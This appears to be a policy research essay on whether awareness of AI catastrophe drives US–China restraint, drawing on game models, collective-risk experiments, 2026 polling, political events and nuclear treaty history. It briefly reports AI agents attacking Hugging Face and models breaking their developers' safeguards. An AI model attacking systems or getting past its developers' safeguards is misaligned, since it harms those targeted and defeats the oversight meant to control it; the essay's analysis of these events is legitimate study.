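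An opinion article in The New Indian Express uses the model to criticise Amodei, whose plan combines a slowdown with export controls on chips. It argues that he is preparing for Subversion, and that the laggard will stop racing only when it fears catastrophe more, whatever happens to its chip supply. The article is right that a wider gap does not persuade the laggard to pause in the model, but it does make the laggard less likely to win. When the laggard races against a pausing leader, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 38% to 7.6% and the overall risk of catastrophe from 5.7% to 1.1%. Within the model, export controls can therefore reduce the danger even if the laggard keeps racing.

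A smaller winner's advantage (*W*) makes a pact easier to keep, as the two-state game would suggest. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, equally matched states will keep a pact when the perceived cost of losing control (*C*) is above 0.8, instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new government institutes as signs that *C* is rising, and infer that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But they hold the other parameters constant. The New Indian Express reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", which amounts to setting *W* at its maximum.

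In the model, one state still wins even when both pause, so "pausing" means developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. A real moratorium, in which nobody gets the prize, would appeal less to a government that wants it. Roussel and colleagues also find that a higher σ favours a pause. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always succeeds in their equations, so σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner. The 15% risk is their own estimate, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10% chance.

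### What people do when a shared disaster threatens

Experiments can test whether people respond to danger as these games predict. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six. Each student started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120 by the end, an average of €20 each, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest, depending on the group. They knew this probability from the start.

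At a 90% risk, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50% one group did, and at 10% none did.

The groups facing a 10% risk had a financial reason not to cooperate, since a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 on average, compared with €20 for a player who paid a fair share. At 50%, the expected amounts were equal. Saving the group was clearly better only at 90%, where a player could expect to keep just €4 if everyone gave nothing. People cooperated more when they knew the danger was high, which supports the claim that awareness matters. But half of the groups at 90% still failed, even though every player knew the odds.

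Those players could not talk to each other, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, allowed some communication. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student money to buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge to buy a number of chips, and everyone saw the proposals and pledges.

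With a known threshold of 150 and a known loss of €15, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups faced certain disaster and the tenth reduced its risk only to 93%. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, seven groups faced certain disaster and the lowest risk among the other three was 80%.

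The students facing an unknown threshold were at least as worried as those who knew it. On average they proposed a higher target, 166 chips compared with 152, but they bought only 77, compared with 151. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while 82% of those who didn't know it bought fewer than they had pledged.

### Why an uncertain threshold defeats cooperation

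When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, no player can safely cut back. Contributing one expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back, while withholding it would cost €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

If the threshold might be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Disaster would cost a player €15, so a player who leaves out an expensive chip saves €0.95 and loses €0.15 on average. Each player still wants the group to succeed, but all of them can make the same calculation, and the group falls far short.

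This reasoning predicts where cooperation should fail. It pays to buy the last chip only if €15 divided by the width of the range is more than €0.95, which means that the range must be narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five ranges, using 100 students for each:

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
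|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, only slightly wider, every group failed. (The figures for the narrowest and widest cases match those from 2012, so they may not be independent evidence.)

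Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people can no longer control it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that the line between highly capable AI and superintelligence has no precise definition, and that a system's behaviour before it crosses the line does not tell us how it will behave afterwards. So two governments could agree that crossing the line would be terrible, yet each could reasonably think that its own next model was unlikely to cross it. If the line were equally likely to lie at any of the next 20 generations of models, the next one would have a 5% chance of crossing it. A government that expected large benefits from that model might accept the risk, and might reason the same way about the model after that.

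This suggests that evidence about where the danger begins would sometimes help cooperation more than further warnings about how bad it would be. The size of the disaster also matters. In the experiment, the widest range that allows cooperation is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses larger than €15, but a loss of €150 would have raised that limit to about 158 chips, so even the range from 100 to 200 should have left room for success. A loss of control over superintelligence might be bad enough that states would cooperate despite great uncertainty, as long as they saw it as that bad.

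A warning might help if it arrives in time to narrow the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people, in groups of six, play ten rounds of a game like the one Milinski and colleagues used. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower of these two ranges increased cooperation and reduced the chance of disaster, and it did not do so reliably. An AI accident would probably be less informative than either warning, because it would show that one system had been dangerous without showing how close others were to the threshold.

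Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the long period of ambiguity before AGI is a main source of danger because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. That could be true if the powers can learn where they stand without harm, but faster development would be a bad way to find a point of no return.

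Governments could also agree on a threshold of their own, such as a limit on the compute used to train a model. Everyone would then know the limit, but exceeding it would not automatically bring disaster, so governments would have to punish violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions, like those in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### From students to states

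Students playing for a few euros differ from governments in some ways that make the experiments look too hopeful. The experimenters told the players the odds of disaster, and the players had no reason to doubt them, whereas the American and Chinese governments may never agree on the odds of losing control of AI. More importantly, the players were tempted only to save money and could win nothing by beating the others, so the experiments test how people respond to a shared danger when there is no prize for winning.

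Researchers have designed games that look more like an AI race. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company forward one and a half times as fast and pays more in every round, whatever the other company does. But the risk builds up only for the company that takes it, so the game leaves out the shared catastrophe that drives the argument for coordination.

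Other differences suggest that states might do better than students. The players were anonymous and chose how much to give without knowing what the others would give. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect each other and punish cheating. There are also only two leading AI powers, so neither can easily believe that its own choice makes no difference. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* similarly argues that large emitters such as China and the United States would have a selfish reason to cut emissions if they were confident that enough others would.

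Governments also act on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had students play a collective-risk game through representatives, whom the groups could re-elect or vote out. The groups chose tough bargainers, who held back their own contributions and pushed others into making up the shortfall. That can work when somebody gives way, but it would be risky between two powers that had both chosen such leaders.

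Milinski accepts that real negotiations are more complicated, but according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* he is convinced that the games capture the basic interaction correctly. Climate diplomacy gives him some support, since countries agreed on a target of 2°C and then pledged too little to reach it, much as the students did. Countries also had other reasons for pledging too little, including the cost of replacing fossil fuels. The experiments can show which conditions help people cooperate, but they don't show that a pact on AI has an 80% or a 0% chance of success. People cooperated more when the danger was high and when they knew where it began.

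### Why private concern is not enough

In all these experiments, everyone received the same instructions and knew that the others had too. This made the danger common knowledge, an advantage that governments don't start with.

Suppose that A and B, in the two-state game with a prize of 10, both put C at 100. Each would keep a pact that it trusted. But A thinks there is a 70% chance that B puts C at only 40, in which case B will race whatever A does. A can then be at most 30% sure that B will hold back, which is less than the 38% it needs, so A races. If B has the same doubts about A, it races too, even though neither state wants a race.

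Suppose next that A's spies discover that B is just as frightened as A. A may still think that B doesn't know about A's fears. A would then expect B to race in self-defence, and its best reply would be to race too. Even accurate private knowledge leaves room for such doubts. Each government must learn about the danger in a way that lets it see the other learning the same thing, for example through a joint statement or a test that officials from both countries attend.

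*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* offers some indirect evidence that openness helps. In a collective-risk game, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Free riders didn't respond to these messages, but cooperative players became more willing to keep cooperating when the group fell behind. The messages may also have cheered people up, so the result doesn't show that common knowledge was the cause.

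States have tried to build a shared understanding of climate change through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the science. *The global politics of scientific consensus* argues that states also use the panel to bargain, by pushing for accounts of the science that strengthen their own position. An international body on AI risk would face the same pressure. Suppose that A puts C at 200 and B puts it at 40. A will hold back even if B races, and B will race and win. B therefore gains if A becomes very alarmed, so A has reason to suspect that B's warnings are a tactic. This may be one reason Beijing was so quick to dismiss American companies' calls for a slowdown.

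Even with perfect common knowledge of the danger, the assurance game would have two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. A government can know that its rival would prefer mutual restraint and still not know which outcome the rival expects. A state is also not a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration must think about the next election, and a successor might put C at 40. If the prize is large enough to create a prisoner's dilemma, each side also has a reason to cheat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that they will sabotage each other, even though cooperation would give them the highest economic growth.

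Awareness can still make trust easier. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment trusted one another more when they knew the threshold, because each could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. But two of the groups that knew both the threshold and the loss failed. In each, one person bought far fewer chips than pledged, and the others could not see this until the buying was over.

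## What do publics and leaders believe, and has alarm changed policy?

Everyone in the games and experiments knew how bad the disaster would be, whereas publics and governments have only beliefs about AI. Pollsters get very different answers about those beliefs depending on how they ask. Within about a month in the autumn of 2026, three American pollsters put the share of people worried about AI destroying humanity at 73%, 63% and 33%.

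Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the highest figure, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These answers need not conflict, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned and tell Ipsos that the risk was not high.

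Other dangers worry people more. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main fear was of self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A government can tackle job losses at home, so public concern about them gives it no reason to seek an international agreement.

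The concern also predates the events of 2026. Each year since 2021, the non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned, more excited or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly moved since. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, found 52% more concerned and 9% more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

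### Support for slowing down

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

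In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down the development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until somebody could evaluate its safety.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI can depend heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from an online volunteer panel. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The survey could therefore be cited as evidence that most voters want a ban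 or that few do. The safest reading is that voters dislike having no rules and will accept a ban if they are offered nothing milder.

Even the effect of age depends on the survey. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But in the Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, so both results may be right, but the Ipsos sample is more reliable because it was random.

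### Slowing down when China might not

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually point to China, so polls are more informative when they mention that competition. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters favoured developing AI carefully, while two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% put speed first. Gallup's partner on the poll was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with keeping America ahead, which had no obvious interest in that result.

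Neither question included a warning that caution would lose America its lead. The Politico poll did mention the possibility of falling behind, and respondents were divided over whether they would accept it. But when the polling firm Change Research described a similar drawback to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority still chose stricter regulation, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Voters may find "regulation" easier to accept than "slowing down". In September 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute presented five versions of the argument that America should develop advanced AI before China does. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that most respondents were unpersuaded each time.

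Americans want to slow AI down but also think the United States must develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which is based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Similarly, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 81% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of staying ahead of other countries, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. These wishes are compatible if China slows down too, and the purpose of an agreement would be to make that happen.

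Pollsters have seldom asked about such an agreement. The closest result is the AI Policy Institute's finding that 55% of voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. This is weak evidence that Americans want a treaty with China, because the question was about allies and because coordination was less popular in both parties than denying technology to adversaries. Among Republicans, 72% supported export controls on AI and 49% supported coordination. Among Democrats, the figures were 61% and 55%.

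Many Americans also misjudge the AI race. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were not sure, although American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. A voter who believes China is already ahead has little reason to favour a policy that would let it get further ahead. The British firm Public First got a quite different answer from Americans when it surveyed over 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to *People around the world see a winner on AI*, just over half of American respondents saw their own country as the dominant AI power, while people in France, Canada and Britain mostly named China.

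Polls suggest that people in other countries are less worried about AI than Americans are. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, the median share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States. The survey did not include China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people who are optimistic about AI products may still worry about superintelligence. Still, these figures provide no evidence that the Chinese public is pressing its government for restraint.

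### How much AI matters to voters

People can be worried about AI and still vote on something else. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gave the percentage of registered voters who called each of 16 issues very important to their vote. These are some of them:

| Issue | Supporters of Democratic candidates | Supporters of Republican candidates | All voters |
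|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 88 | 82 | 84 |
| Future of democracy | 85 | 69 | 73 |
| Healthcare | 82 | 53 | 68 |
| Immigration | 53 | 72 | 59 |
| Guns | 40 | 54 | 45 |
| AI | 54 | 34 | 44 |
| Environment and climate | 66 | 15 | 41 |

PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

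Data centres are a more immediate political problem. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, and 8% liked such leaders. A politician could satisfy those voters by having the data centre built in another county, which would not affect the AI race.

AI safety may still win some votes. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. Neither party has won broad trust on the issue, since 49% of the Ipsos respondents trusted neither with AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania describes a public that is concerned across party lines and is waiting to see what politicians do.

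### Petitions, resignations and a bill

The Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 appeal for a conditional ban, had an unusually broad list of signatories. Two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman and Amodei had both signed the one-sentence warning of 2023 but did not sign this appeal, which sought a ban that would have stopped their own work. The list shows that concern extends well beyond one party or profession, but few of the best-known signatories held any power over AI policy.

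In 2026 more of the warnings came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was one. In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself, and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out in reply that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so, Common Dreams reports. Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

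Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. It had not become law by the end of November. The act would bind only companies within reach of American law, so its supporters would need either an agreement with China or a belief that holding back is right whatever China does, as a state with a very high C believes in the two-state game. Fithian wants an immediate stop and a deal with China to make it international.

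### Claude Mythos and the talks with China

If the awareness claim is right, governments will move towards agreement after an event that shows them the danger. Two events in 2026 offer a rough test.

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to a vetted group of partners working on defence, because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Within weeks, officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm about Mythos had led Washington and Beijing to quietly discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI.

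The earlier talks had gone badly. When the United States and China first discussed AI dangers at a high level, in California in 2023, Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up a channel for dialogue. But at a follow-up meeting in Geneva in 2024, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. After Mythos, he told the newspaper, "That's all changed in the past few weeks."

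The timing supports the claim that awareness matters. An administration that had neglected the subject for over a year took it up just after a frightening demonstration, though the president and the rival had not changed. Both governments also learned about Mythos at about the same time, and each could see that the other had. This is close to the common knowledge that players need to cooperate in an assurance game.

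But Trump was about to visit Beijing, and governments want something to announce at a summit. A senior official who briefed reporters before the trip compared the proposed line to those the two countries have "in many areas", and said the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to open the conversation. The visit may therefore explain the timing of the talks, although Mythos determined their subject.

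The two governments may also have feared different things. Officials saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, which is a reason both to want one and to want limits. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair", and that leaders of top Chinese labs were complaining that they lacked the computing power to compete. If Beijing was alarmed about falling behind, talks would have appealed to it as a way to gain concessions. The Los Angeles Times suggests that Beijing could use the fact that it is behind to get easier terms, and notes that Washington now thinks the deal that brought China into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage.

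The two sides discussed only the weakest form of coordination, which even two governments in a prisoner's dilemma could want. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Alarm over Mythos probably helped get the two governments talking, but there is no sign that it made either willing to give anything up.

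### The attack on Hugging Face

The second event, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, came closer to the danger researchers have in mind. Reports that Anthropic and Meta models had broken their developers' safeguards added to the concern. In September Amodei called for pacing, OpenAI paused some training, 22 national and European leaders asked for mandatory testing, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

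People who wanted stronger measures cited the danger. Sanders, quoted in Common Dreams, argued that when you are racing towards a cliff, you "hit the brakes".

President Trump, by contrast, has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the ABC report, and he resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain. At the end of September he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The voluntary measures, which included outside evaluations of models, went further than what the administration had asked for before but created no binding federal rules.

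It is hard to say how much the attack contributed even to this, because several incidents came close together. An election was also about five weeks away, and 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so he had a reason to be seen acting whether or not he believed the warnings. Sanders combined his appeal for a ban in November with demands for a moratorium on data centres and an end to the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs", so his case rested partly on economic grievance.

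The companies' motives were also mixed, and their lobbying may not have matched their public alarm. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft from October, which he said would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

Mythos seems to have moved the White House further towards cooperation with China than the attack moved it towards limits on American companies, although the attack was better evidence that people might lose control of AI. One likely reason is that the administration could set up a hotline without weakening its position in the race, whereas slowing down OpenAI or Anthropic would have meant giving up something it valued.

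### Leaders who take high stakes as a reason to race

Trump thinks AI is important. In statements that Pew quotes, he has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and that it is in a race for global dominance. Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead expresses the same belief. In the two-state game, both men treat the prize as very large, and Trump, at least, treats the catastrophe as small. Their belief that AI is important doesn't refute the awareness claim, which is about awareness of danger.

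Some of Trump's voters support racing to lead in AI. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Ipsos found that 80% of "MAGA" Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. But 54% of all Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate the technology, so he could probably tighten the rules without losing his party's support.

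Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the AP she could not see why America should answer China with "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

Beijing is sceptical for different reasons. It dismissed the September appeals as a Cold War tactic, which fits Sullivan's view that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". He also thinks they are less convinced than Americans that human-level AI is close, and so found talk of losing control abstract. Scott Kennedy, who studies Chinese business at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says China is concentrating on spreading AI through its economy and sees "multiple races" instead of one. Others in Washington suspect a hidden programme, and Remler thinks China is behind because it lacks chips, not by choice.

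If Sullivan and Kennedy are right, Beijing rates both the potential gains and the potential catastrophe from superintelligence lower than American researchers do. It might therefore not race very hard to build superintelligence, but it would also see little reason to make concessions for a treaty to prevent it. Persuading Chinese leaders that superintelligence is near could end their indifference without making them cautious.

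### Who was alarmed, and whether it lasted

Public concern about AI barely changed, so it cannot explain what changed in 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in August 2023, 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that ordinary people seemed much more cautious than elites. For almost three years afterward, the federal government did little to slow AI development.

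The shocks of 2026 did not raise public concern much either. In mid-May, a month after Mythos, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). About two weeks later, YouGov found 65%. AP-NORC found 64% in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, though it used a different sample. Quinnipiac found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March. Gallup reports that attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, so opinion has changed somewhat, but mostly gradually.

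The people who changed their behaviour were a few officials and company heads who had seen what the new systems could do. In the spring they were in the White House, and a channel to Beijing was under discussion again, but in the autumn they were mostly outside it, and the result was a voluntary promise. Elite awareness therefore explains what happened in 2026 better than public awareness does, though it mattered most when the alarmed people held office and the remedy required little of them.

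Public concern may matter more from 2027, since Democrats won control of Congress and their voters are much more likely than Republicans to call AI very important. Sanders has asked the new majority to pass the pause and the ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has said that action "can't wait until 2027". Most people would probably accept stricter rules, and have been ready to for years. But more than half of voters do not consider AI very important to their vote, so legislators can still ignore the issue with little risk of losing their seats over it.

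## What do earlier agreements on dangerous technologies show?

Governments have tried before to limit technologies that frightened them. Five attempts between 1946 and 1987 help test the claim that awareness of the stakes matters: the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They differ in what they limited, whether anyone could detect a breach, who stood to lose, and how much the public knew and cared. The Biological Weapons Convention went badly, and so did the Baruch Plan, even though the public was thoroughly frightened of the atomic bomb.

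### The Baruch Plan (1946)

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, American consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer finished a plan under which no country would own the means of making an atomic bomb. A UN authority would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work. Countries could run nuclear power stations on fuel that Oppenheimer wrongly believed could not be turned into explosives. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

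Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal at the United Nations, told the delegates that they were there to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He also made the terms harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted to punish violators without any Security Council veto and to survey Soviet resources first, while the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that Moscow held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

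Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, they would consider how to make sure everyone complied only after that. At the end of 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

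Better drafting would probably not have solved the problem of checking compliance. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet factories to bomb. Stalin publicly said strict international control was necessary, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that he had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and that forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

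Americans were alarmed, but their views were inconsistent. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% expected other countries to build one soon. A month later, 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% wanted the Security Council to control them. Public pressure led Truman to commit to international control before his secretary of state had asked Moscow for anything in return. Then, in February 1946, newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring, and support for cooperation fell, even among scientists.

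The people who made the decisions were less worried than the public. Stalin does not appear to have feared the bomb's effects or an arms race. Most American policymakers looked no more than a decade ahead and expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. In terms of the two-state game, both governments valued the prize highly and gave little weight to the catastrophe. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

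Fear also led some people to recommend war. A man who heard the philosopher Bertrand Russell speak in those years recalled him arguing that America should attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons before the Soviets had any.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that its failure was "overdetermined". They can imagine it succeeding only in a very different world, for example if the two powers had been equally strong, or if policymakers had been radically more concerned about an arms race. The second example is close to the claim that awareness of the stakes matters. But they warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

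Moscow rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is one of 43 drawing on nuclear history that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Chinese critics have made much the same complaint about Amodei's plan to slow down AI while tightening chip controls. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

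### The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)

The next nuclear danger to alarm the public was fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. One crew member died and others fell ill. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to all testing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, researchers in the Baby Tooth Survey found a marked rise in radioactive strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing began, a danger parents could understand without knowing any deterrence theory.

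Negotiators spent years on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Both superpowers informally stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries could not agree on inspections. Seismologists had trouble telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to Soviet territory. The Soviet Union considered this espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article.

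After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped underground tests from their talks on a nuclear test ban. Each country could detect the other's tests in the air, in space and under water from a distance, so neither had to let inspectors in. Their negotiators finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The weapons laboratories lost little because they could keep testing underground, and both countries went on to conduct more tests there than they ever had in the open.

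Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public concern about fallout with forcing governments to negotiate. Declassified American records suggest more mixed motives. The National Security Archive at George Washington University lists world opinion and pressure from allies among the concerns behind the American position, along with the state of the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Fear of fallout was also strong for most of a decade before the treaty. It kept a test ban under discussion, but the two governments signed only after they had come close to war and had found a ban that did not require inspectors.

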